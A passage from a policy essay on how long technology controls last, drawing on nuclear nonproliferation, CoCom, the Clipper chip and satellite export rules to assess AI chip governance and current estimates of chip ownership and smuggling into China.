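Even a measure that lasts may be the wrong choice if the danger comes soon. Suppose measure A, such as a stricter export ban, reduces risk by 10 units a year at first, but its effect halves every 2 years. Measure B, such as a trained inspectorate, starts at only 3 units a year but halves every 20 years. If the effects decline smoothly, the total over all time is the starting rate multiplied by the half-life and divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2:

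A: 10 × 2 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 29 units

B: 3 × 20 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 87 units

| Years from start | A's yearly rate | B's yearly rate | A's total so far | B's total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 14.4 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 23.8 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 28.0 | 25.4 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 28.8 | 43.3 |

B is worth three times as much as A in the end. Its yearly rate overtakes A's after 3.9 years, but its total doesn't overtake A's until between years 11 and 12.

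The right comparison depends on when the danger is likely to come. If it is equally likely every year, a government should compare totals up to the last year it cares about. If it expects the danger at a particular time, it should compare the rates at that time. A government that expects the most dangerous systems in two years should choose A, while one that expects them in eight should choose B, even though A's total will still be ahead.

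Delay also changes the result. If B takes five and a half years to start working, as on-chip metering might, its total doesn't overtake A's until about year 17. B would still give more protection than A from the day it started, because A's rate would have fallen to 1.5 by then.

A half-life of 20 years means losing about 3.4% of the effect each year. For comparison, Patashnik cites research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell on American government programmes. In its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially, and about a 1% chance of outright termination. If every such change destroyed the programme's value, its half-life would be roughly 14 to 17 years. Many changes do less damage, so 20 years is plausible for a domestic institution, though we can infer little about international ones from these figures.

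The calculation also treats the two measures as independent, but a strict export ban may make the target country less willing to admit inspectors, so choosing A now could reduce B's value later.

### Features that should predict survival

Together, these theories suggest what a lasting measure should look like. Each prediction could be wrong, and the last column of the table gives evidence that would count against it.

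| Feature | Why it should help | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Members get something they could not easily replace, such as reliable information | They have a reason to stay when nobody can force them (Keohane) | Members leave once the pressure ends, although they still benefit |
| The rules also bind the leading state | Weaker states have less to fear from joining (Ikenberry) | One-sided arrangements last just as long |
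| Firms and officials have invested in it | They would lose by its repeal (Pierson; Patashnik) | Governments scrap it despite heavy investment |
| An organised group benefits early | It has defenders before opponents regroup (Patashnik) | Measures with early costs and late benefits last just as long |
| Several parties or institutions must agree to end it | One change of government is not enough (Pierson) | Executive orders last as long as laws |
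| Its operators cannot use it to cut members off | Members have less reason to build a substitute (Farrell and Newman) | Members stay after someone has used it as a weapon |
| Officials can update its details without starting again | It can follow the technology (Collingridge) | Fixed rules remain useful as the technology changes |

Realists would not expect any of these features to save an international institution once the strongest states wanted it gone. The best tests are therefore cases where control of a technology did spread, as it did under the nuclear nonproliferation treaty.

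## What the nuclear nonproliferation case shows

In 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it and its partners controlled nearly all uranium production. By the end of 1964 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested weapons too. Governments tried to set up lasting controls before and after this spread, so their record helps show how far a country can use a temporary lead to establish them.

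A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium, which forms in reactors, or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most power stations and to about 90% for weapons. The same machines can do both, so a country that enriches uranium for its own reactors already has equipment that could enrich it for a bomb.

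### The attempt to corner the world's uranium

In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium ore. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to the Nuclear Museum, he wanted the trust to supply the project and keep ore away from other countries, especially the Soviet Union. His staff searched tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages, to locate the world's uranium.

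By the end of 1945 the plan seemed to be working. In a secret letter, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's group of countries controlled 97% of uranium output, but only 35% of the large, low-grade deposits that might come into production in ten years or more if cost were ignored. Russia and Argentina had the rest of those deposits. Groves considered Russia's ores far inferior and expected them to stay out of use "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

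Stalin disregarded the costs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites one historian's estimate that the Soviet atomic programme cost more than the American one. Soviet teams found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and the Soviet Union later mined ore in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. General Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons.

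The 97% figure described a market in which buyers cared about cost, and market shares in the AI supply chain are limited in the same way. TSMC's share of about 90% in advanced packaging reflects what customers choose when they can buy the best, so it is a poor guide to what a government could produce if it accepted worse chips at a much higher price.

In September 1944, two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years and that nobody could monopolise the raw materials. American officials nevertheless expected their nuclear monopoly to last. One war plan assumed it would probably continue until 1956. In 1948 Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Many policymakers were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb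 in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

The Trust may have delayed that test, but nobody has reliably measured by how much. It also made diplomacy harder, because any talks on controlling atomic energy risked exposing the secret purchases.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States proposed, at least officially, to give up its nuclear monopoly. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with advice from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, published a plan for a United Nations authority that would own all uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The committee believed that inspection alone could never be enough. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Los Alamos National Laboratory says the plan relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement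 rather than immediate punishment.

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a tougher version in June. He added swift punishment for violators and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. The first step would be a survey of Soviet uranium. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end, and could keep making them in the meantime. The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months, then rely on their own laws to punish violations. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

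The order of the steps mattered because each one helped one side more than the other. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, said the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium reserves. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Inspection raised a similar problem, because checks thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb.

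Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan. Historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of international control. The monopoly itself made the United States less willing to compromise, because officials who expected a long lead did not fear an arms race and hoped to use the bomb as diplomatic leverage. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal military strength, both nuclear and conventional, among the changes that might have made agreement possible.

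If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, a country with a large lead is poorly placed to bargain with its main rival. American control of chips might persuade countries that want to buy chips to accept inspections, but it might also make an agreement with China harder to reach. But Zaidi and Dafoe treat the episode as a single case, and they know much more about American decisions than Soviet ones.

The belief that time is running out can also encourage force or threats of force, as easily as it encourages building institutions. During the American nuclear monopoly, several American generals wanted to use force before the Soviet Union had the bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for the United States to threaten war. War-weariness, a small arsenal (13 bombs at the end of 1947) and overconfidence all discouraged this.

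### What governments built after the monopoly

In 1953 President Eisenhower made a more modest offer to help other countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes if they accepted checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, the same year scientists from both blocs began their unofficial Pugwash conferences. The IAEA's main leverage was that many countries wanted reactors and fuel that only a few could supply. Its inspections and accounting checks, called safeguards, at first covered only particular plants and materials.

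Nuclear suppliers weakened their leverage by competing with one another. Gheorghe describes a free market in nuclear technology that emerged in the 1950s and played a key role in India's programme. Canada gave India a research reactor as development aid, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use them peacefully, but IAEA safeguards did not apply. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 test. The suppliers still had a large technical lead when they gave up much of the control it could have given them.

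The United States and the Soviet Union then worked together on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) attribute this cooperation to the two countries' early experience of nuclear weapons spreading, which had disrupted the alliances of both. The United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts in August 1967. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970.

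Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but had to pursue disarmament talks in good faith. All other members gave up the right to acquire such weapons and accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they could share in peaceful nuclear technology. The superpowers wanted a permanent treaty, but other countries would agree only to 25 years, after which members would decide whether to extend it. Any member could leave with three months' notice.

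Enrichment soon became easier to hide. Early American plants pushed uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and needed vast buildings and huge amounts of electricity. Gas centrifuges, which spin the gas so that the heavier atoms move outwards, use far less power and fit into ordinary industrial buildings. In 1975 Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor on a European centrifuge project, took designs home to Pakistan. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

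India's test prompted seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, to meet in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common conditions for nuclear exports. The group depended on concentrated supply. It could make Pakistan's purchases slower and more difficult, but Pakistan bought components separately, built its own centrifuges and tested weapons in 1998. As more countries learned to make nuclear equipment, the group admitted many of them, including China in 2004. This kept much of the market under its rules, though a larger group finds it harder to agree.

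Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large secret enrichment programme. Under the agreements then in force, inspectors had focused mainly on what governments declared. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access to undeclared sites and more scope to take environmental samples, such as swabs that can pick up traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 countries have brought it into force. The discovery in Iraq gave governments a reason to accept the protocol, and the IAEA already had staff and procedures to build on.

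When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25-year term ended in 1995, its members extended it indefinitely without a vote. The nuclear powers had promised to complete a test ban and make progress on disarmament, and a separate resolution called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Control of enrichment had little to do with the extension. The members without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse, which had been one of their best ways to press for disarmament.

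Concentrated supply mattered to some of these measures at the start and to others throughout.

| Measure | Needed to set it up? | Needed to keep it running? | Needed for it to be worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards (from 1957) | Largely; buyers accepted checks to get reactors and fuel | No; host states' consent is enough | No |
| NPT (1970) | Partly; the superpowers' influence over allies also mattered | No | No |
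| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | Yes | Yes, though new suppliers can join | Yes |
| Indefinite extension (1995) | No | No | No |
| Additional Protocol (1997) | No | No | No; it matters more when more countries can build hidden plants |

The measures that depended least on controlling supply came last, and they improved existing institutions. The Additional Protocol, for example, came more than twenty years after Khan took the centrifuge designs. This pattern supports Keohane's view that states may keep and develop a regime they could not have created from nothing. It gives weaker support to the idea that leaders must build everything before their lead ends.

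### Nine nuclear powers, and why there are not more

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, counts nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and left. South Africa built six weapons, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

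The comparison overstates the treaty's effect. Kennedy was describing a danger, and many countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one. Countries that did want one also had reason not to join, so members' good behaviour partly reflects who chose to join.

The low number has other explanations. American security guarantees gave West Germany and Japan less need for weapons of their own. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on its protection, to stop work that could have led to a bomb. A weapons programme was also expensive, and for many governments the benefits were doubtful.

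Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty and superpower pressure depended on each other. Widespread restraint required the superpowers to jointly coerce some countries, but they could manage this only if most others complied voluntarily in exchange for the treaty's benefits. To test this, they examined how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or comply. They found support for their theory, which implies that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, although earlier studies had found otherwise. Their data are more direct evidence of how the superpowers behaved than of how many countries would have built weapons without the treaty.

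Kaplow (2013) argues that states judge whether others will keep their commitments to a regime partly by its past record, and finds strong support for this in data on nuclear violations. His theory also explains how an institution can persist with poor compliance while its members leave its rules unchanged, so survival alone is weak evidence of success.

Which of these explanations is right affects what governments could copy for AI. They can draft a treaty and train inspectors fairly easily. If joint pressure was the main limit on proliferation, the United States and China would have to restrain their own partners as well as each other. If the main limit was the cost of a bomb, the nuclear record gives little reason for optimism about AI, because the cost of reaching a given AI capability falls so quickly.

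### Withdrawals, evasions and expired limits

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Iraq and Libya ran secret nuclear weapons programmes while they were parties to the treaty. International inspections helped expose some violations, but the treaty gave the IAEA no force of its own to stop them.

Iran is the most serious current case. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports further strikes in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Iran has not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade, remains unaccounted for. In the most recent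 quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that they have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025.

According to the Russian newspaper *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026), the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said in November 2026 that parliament was ready to pass a law on leaving the NPT once the country's leaders decided to. The IAEA can keep its experts, laboratories and legal rights and still lose track of the most important nuclear material. In 1946 Soviet leaders worried that inspections would help an enemy choose its targets, and the attacks make that fear more plausible. Governments may now ask whether admitting inspectors makes them any safer, and China could ask the same about inspections of its data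 centres.

Limits on the largest arsenals have fared worse than the NPT. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that these weapons now have no treaty cap for the first time since 1972. New START had detailed procedures for inspection and data exchange, but it could not continue without a new agreement.

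The NPT continues unless its members leave, so it can survive long periods of disagreement. In May 2026 its review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how the United States insisted on a sentence that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Do Hung Viet, the conference's president, called the result "disastrous for this regime". Yet the members expressed general support for the treaty and agreed to meet again in 2031.

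At the same conference, the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Ikenberry's theory suggests that rules should last longer when they also bind the leading states. The NPT binds the nuclear powers far less than its other members and has still lasted 56 years, which counts somewhat against that prediction. The unequal terms have also left a grievance that members raise at every review conference.

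### Where the analogy with AI holds and fails

AI chips resemble nuclear material in some useful ways. Both are physical goods that inspectors can count, and only a few suppliers have mastered the most difficult steps in making them. Both have peaceful and military uses, so governments can offer access in return for inspections. Zaidi and Dafoe also see a parallel between AI and the early nuclear years, when leaders had to make policy for a powerful, fast-changing technology whose effects they did not yet understand.

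The amount of material that matters is much more stable in the nuclear case. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. Imagine that better methods cut this amount threefold every year, the slower of the common estimates for AI algorithms:

after 3 years: 25 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.93 kilograms

after 10 years: 25 ÷ 3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0004 kilograms, or less than half a gram

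Nuclear inspectors could not account for material that precisely. This is why Barnett's strict AI regime limits research, whereas the NPT protects research for peaceful purposes.

Inspectors can weigh the plutonium that a country hands over, but Barnett noted that nobody can prove every copy of a model is gone. Enriched uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can use years later to learn what a plant produced. An ordinary AI chip keeps no lasting record of what it computed, so inspectors would need logs or other evidence that someone had arranged in advance to collect.

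States funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies lead AI development. A treaty could bind those companies only through national law, and many of them would have a commercial reason to resist it. Their customers might resist too, because AI is already useful in much of the economy. In 1946 few people had anything to lose from strict limits on nuclear power, since there were no nuclear power stations. AI's wide usefulness could also help a treaty, because governments have more to offer countries that join. But it is often hard to provide a general-purpose AI model without its dangerous uses, whereas a nuclear supplier can provide low-enriched fuel that is unsuitable for a bomb.

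Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons bring little strategic value once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack. They see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful, so the leading countries might find it harder to accept a limit. The destruction of Hiroshima also gave the public a clear picture of the danger, but AI's worst risks may not become visible before governments have to act. However, Zaidi and Dafoe considered today's great powers less hostile and better informed about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union were. They wrote this in 2021, before the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips.

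Advocates of AI agreements draw different conclusions from this history. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes the Baruch Plan as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit humanity. It treats the SALT agreements of the 1970s as more encouraging, because bitter rivals accepted limits on their weapons. But the Soviet Union had largely caught up with the United States by then, so SALT also fits the view that rivals bargain more easily as equals. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that targeted partial measures may be much more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The example of the IAEA supports that conclusion, although partial measures would be a poor substitute for a monopoly if one AI system could cause a catastrophe.

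Time may be the largest difference between nuclear and AI governance. Nearly 25 years passed between the first nuclear test and the NPT's entry into force, and another 27 before the Additional Protocol gave inspectors a better chance of finding hidden plants. Governments could learn from India and Iraq because few countries managed to build a bomb in the meantime. AI may leave less time for such learning, because the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by about four months.

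## What other technology controls left behind

Companies want to sell AI chips, and most customers use them lawfully. In this respect the chips are more like machine tools, encryption and communications satellites than like bombs. The United States, alone or with its allies, tried to control all three while it had a strong position in them.

### CoCom and the loss of the veto

From 1949 to 1994, Western countries used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to limit the technology they sold to communist states. By the end it had 17 members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006) explains that CoCom was not based on a treaty. Officials met in Paris to agree on technical specifications for the goods they would control. They kept three lists, covering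 industrial goods, atomic energy and munitions. Each country then wrote some version of the lists into its own rules and issued its own licences.

Members decided by consensus, so any one of them could block another's sale of a listed item. The United States usually did the blocking. France, Britain and West Germany often seemed more concerned with helping their exporters, and the quality of enforcement varied widely.

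CoCom ended because its members no longer had a common adversary, not because they had lost their technical lead. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States proposed closing CoCom, according to the U.S. House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*. From January 1994 each government decided for itself what to export. The members kept using CoCom's lists while they negotiated a replacement, according to the official history of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

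That replacement began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia, and had 40 by the end of 2005. Its members maintain common lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and tell one another about some of their sales and refusals. But one member may sell what another has refused to sell, which is called undercutting. If the goods are sensitive and essentially identical to ones another member refused in the previous three years, the seller only has to notify the others within 60 days of approving the sale.

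The loss of the veto mattered for machine tools. According to American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure*, US officials refused nearly half the applications to sell them to Chinese users in the mid to late 1990s, while European authorities approved almost all. The magazine is not a neutral source, because it serves an industry that lost those sales.

The United States held up Russian membership until June 1995, when Russia agreed to make no new arms contracts with Iran. But it could use that leverage only once. In 1999, Russia and Ukraine, by then both members, reportedly blocked a US proposal to ban undercutting.

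The lists and licensing offices survived because each government could use them on its own. A shared technical definition of an advanced AI chip, and officials who know how to apply it, could last for the same reason. But a joint refusal to sell such chips to China lasts only while the allies agree that China is the problem.

### The Clipper chip

In the early 1990s, US law classed encryption as a munition. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but needed a State Department licence to export it, which discouraged them from building it into their products at all. In April 1993 the government offered to let them freely export products that used its new Clipper chip, which encrypted calls strongly but let investigators with a lawful wiretap decrypt them.

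The method was called key escrow, because someone other than the user kept a copy of the key. Every Clipper chip had its own permanent key, and two agencies would each hold a share of it that was useless without the other share. When two telephones connected, they agreed on a temporary key for that call. The sending chip encrypted a copy of the temporary key with its permanent key and sent the encrypted copy with the call. Investigators who intercepted the call could ask both agencies for their shares, rebuild the permanent key, decrypt the temporary one and listen.

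The government had influence over suppliers. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone encryption device that gave the government no access. Officials persuaded the company to switch to Clipper and promised to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original model. But Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that no other company ever made a full product based on the system.

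In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a related device lent to him by the National Security Agency (NSA), which had designed the system. The chips were supposed to reject any call that arrived without a valid copy of the temporary key, but Blaze found that this check was too weak. A user could send a copy that investigators could not use, and still keep the strong encryption and talk to ordinary Clipper devices.

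NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the technology had met its basic design objective and that private use was "strictly voluntary". Voluntary use was a bigger problem than the flaw, because a criminal who feared wiretaps could buy a different product instead of using Blaze's trick.

Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a sound design. Software was making encryption almost free, while Clipper required a special chip. A central store of keys would have attracted spies. The NSA also kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts could not check it.

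Foreign buyers had other options too. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption. Some foreign sellers' websites suggested that American products came with red tape and weak protection. According to a US government advisory group's report reprinted in the survey, the German company Brokat broke into internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and had won half the European market. The group also reported that foreign customers often heard that all American encryption contained a back door. Chinese officials have since raised the same suspicion about Nvidia's chips.

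An industry group, Americans for Computer Privacy, helped pay for the survey, and a count of products does not show how many people used them. A 1996 government study that Hoffman and colleagues cite found that American software still dominated world markets. So the United States still led when Clipper failed, but buyers had enough alternatives to refuse one unwelcome feature.

By the end of the decade the government had given up on key escrow and relaxed the export rules, which had been its main leverage for promoting escrow. Mass-market products could now use strong encryption without a special licence. The alternatives outlasted the policy. The Berkman Klein Center's *Encryption Survey* describes a 2016 count that found 546 encryption products from outside the United States, though very few products from the 1999 list were among them.

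Clipper's failure seems to have done investigators little harm at first. Of the 3,194 wiretaps in the official report for 2010, six encountered encryption, and it did not stop investigators from getting evidence in any of those cases. They could often get the unencrypted text from a computer at one end of the conversation. These figures predate the messaging apps that now encrypt most conversations by default, so they don't show whether a working Clipper would be useful today.

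### Satellites and the "ITAR-free" label

For most of the time since 1976, the United States has regulated exports of commercial satellites as weapons, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). In 1996 it moved them to the Commerce Department's lighter rules. A Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed that year, and two American companies helped investigate Chinese launch failures without the required licence. Congress responded with a law that put satellites back under ITAR in 1999.

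The American share of the market then fell. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) measured the fall in three ways:

| US share of the world total | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| The same, geostationary satellites only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

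Counting only geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, leaves out the large groups of low-orbit satellites that American companies launched in the late 1990s. Those launches had raised the American share for a few years. Among geostationary satellites, the American share fell by only ten percentage points.

European companies saw an opportunity in the US export controls. The French manufacturer Alcatel began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites, which contained no parts on the US munitions list and so could be sold to customers who wanted to use Chinese rockets. Its market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), 128 organisations reported that export controls had helped create foreign competitors. One American supplier wrote that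 European customers had asked local firms to design products similar to its own, which those firms then sold in the United States.

The controls may have caused only part of the loss. In the 2007 study, American companies reported that ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or about $0.59 billion a year. Officials had refused fewer than 1% of applications, so most of this came from delays. American satellite makers earned an average of $4.2 billion a year from 2002 to 2006, or 42% of the market. If they had kept 63%, they would have earned $6.3 billion a year, or $2.1 billion more. Even if every lost sale had been a satellite, the reported losses would account for only about 28% of that gap. The companies had a reason to exaggerate their losses, but they also could not count contracts they were never invited to bid on.

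The State Department also blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. In *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, Hoffner (2020) adds the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted several American satellite operators. His best argument is about timing. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year it launches, often three years or more after the order, so much of the fall in 1999–2001 must reflect orders from before the change. The first ITAR-free satellite did not fly until April 2005.

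The American share also recovered while the controls were still in force. By Hoffner's figures, it was already returning to its old level in 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, though he grants that it might have been higher without ITAR. The trade expert William Reinsch had called the lost share "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

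The satellites marketed as ITAR-free contained ITAR-controlled parts. Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, learned from the State Department that some American suppliers had been misclassifying controlled parts since about 2000, SpaceNews reported. By then, the company had already dropped the product line. Controls can push customers to look for substitutes, as Farrell and Newman's theory predicts, but a company that advertises its independence may still rely on the old suppliers. The same caution applies to claims that a country has built an AI chip without foreign technology.

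China acquired satellite technology despite American controls. *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the controls delayed rivals without stopping them. They worked best while only a few places could supply the technology, and lost much of their effect as it became common. Pollpeter (2023) attributes China's progress to Russian help, long-term planning, ample funding and a younger, better-educated workforce. In 2020, Hoffner still considered the size of the delay a question for further research.

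The rules outlasted much of the official support for them. Congress had put satellites under ITAR by law, so the president could not remove them without its permission. The Departments of Defense and State's *Final Report to Congress* (2012) identified two types of satellite that were not purely defence-related and did not belong on the munitions list. Congress gave permission in early 2013, and the change took effect in November 2014. The ban on selling satellites to China stayed. Pierson's warning that a policy can be hard to reverse without being useful fits the fifteen years before the change fairly well.

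### Consent, alternatives and usefulness

The table compares the measures on the same points, with CoCom's veto and its lists in separate rows because only the lists survived.

| Measure | Whose consent did it need? | Did buyers have an alternative? | Did it serve those who had to use it? | What remained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom's veto | Every member government | Few, while members agreed | Governments, while they shared an enemy; exporters lost sales | Nothing |
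| CoCom's lists | Each government, separately | Not applicable | Yes; licensing offices needed them | Successor lists, still in use |
| Clipper chip | Manufacturers and their customers | Yes, including cheap software | Poorly; it offered strong encryption, but with government access | Almost nothing |
| Satellite controls | Congress; foreign customers could go elsewhere | Partly; European satellites still used American parts | No; they added delay and cost | The ban on sales to China |

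The lists did best on these points, and Clipper did worst. An on-chip governance feature for AI would start with one advantage over Clipper, because software could replace an encryption chip but cannot replace an AI chip. A government that made the feature compulsory could therefore expect most buyers to put up with it while rival chips were clearly worse. Once a comparable chip appeared without the feature, buyers would need a reason not to switch. A feature that only let a foreign government watch their hardware would not give them one, but they might stay if it also helped them recover stolen chips.

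Three cases cannot establish this as a rule. They are well known partly because companies fought the controls, which led to surveys, hearings and memoirs. A hardware feature that buyers accepted without complaint would leave much less of a record, so these examples probably make failure look more common than it is. The causes of failure are also hard to separate. Clipper, for example, was expensive, distrusted, optional and flawed, and there is no way to test which of these problems made it fail.

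## What chip counts and factory data show about concentration today

Buyers who disliked the Clipper chip could use cheap software instead, but buyers of AI chips will have alternatives only if another supplier can make comparable chips in quantity. China is trying hardest to become that supplier. No government publishes a census of AI chips, so the best public figures are estimates from sales records, court cases and press reports.

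### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Google's share at about 25%. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the computing power of a given stock of AI chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses each chip's peak speed, which real workloads may not reach.

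To estimate ownership, Epoch AI starts from the revenue that chip companies report, works out how many chips they sold, and divides these among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain figures and reports the median.

Some chips have no named owner. Epoch AI assigns "a significant minority" to other customers but gives no percentage. The five American companies and China account for about 76%, and the AI developer xAI for about another 3%, so the unnamed share is at most about a fifth, or roughly 4 million H100-equivalents. A government that wanted to inspect those chips would first have to find out who bought them, though they are not necessarily missing.

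Concentrated ownership gives the United States leverage that does not depend on who makes the chips. It could require five companies subject to its laws to report on their data centres even if they bought their chips from twenty suppliers. But a list of owners would not show who uses the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025.

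By then, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly three times as many as a year earlier. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The largest cloud companies are raising their spending by about 70% a year, and each dollar buys about 30% more computing power every year. Together these imply growth of about 2.2 times a year (1.7 × 1.3), and Epoch AI considers two to three times plausible.

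### Estimating what smugglers moved

China's 5% share leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock. Adding it would raise China's share to 8–9%, and smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's compute.

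Epoch AI estimates how many chips have been smuggled into China in two ways, by counting chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and by counting those that reach users in China. For the first estimate, it lists cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, although Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

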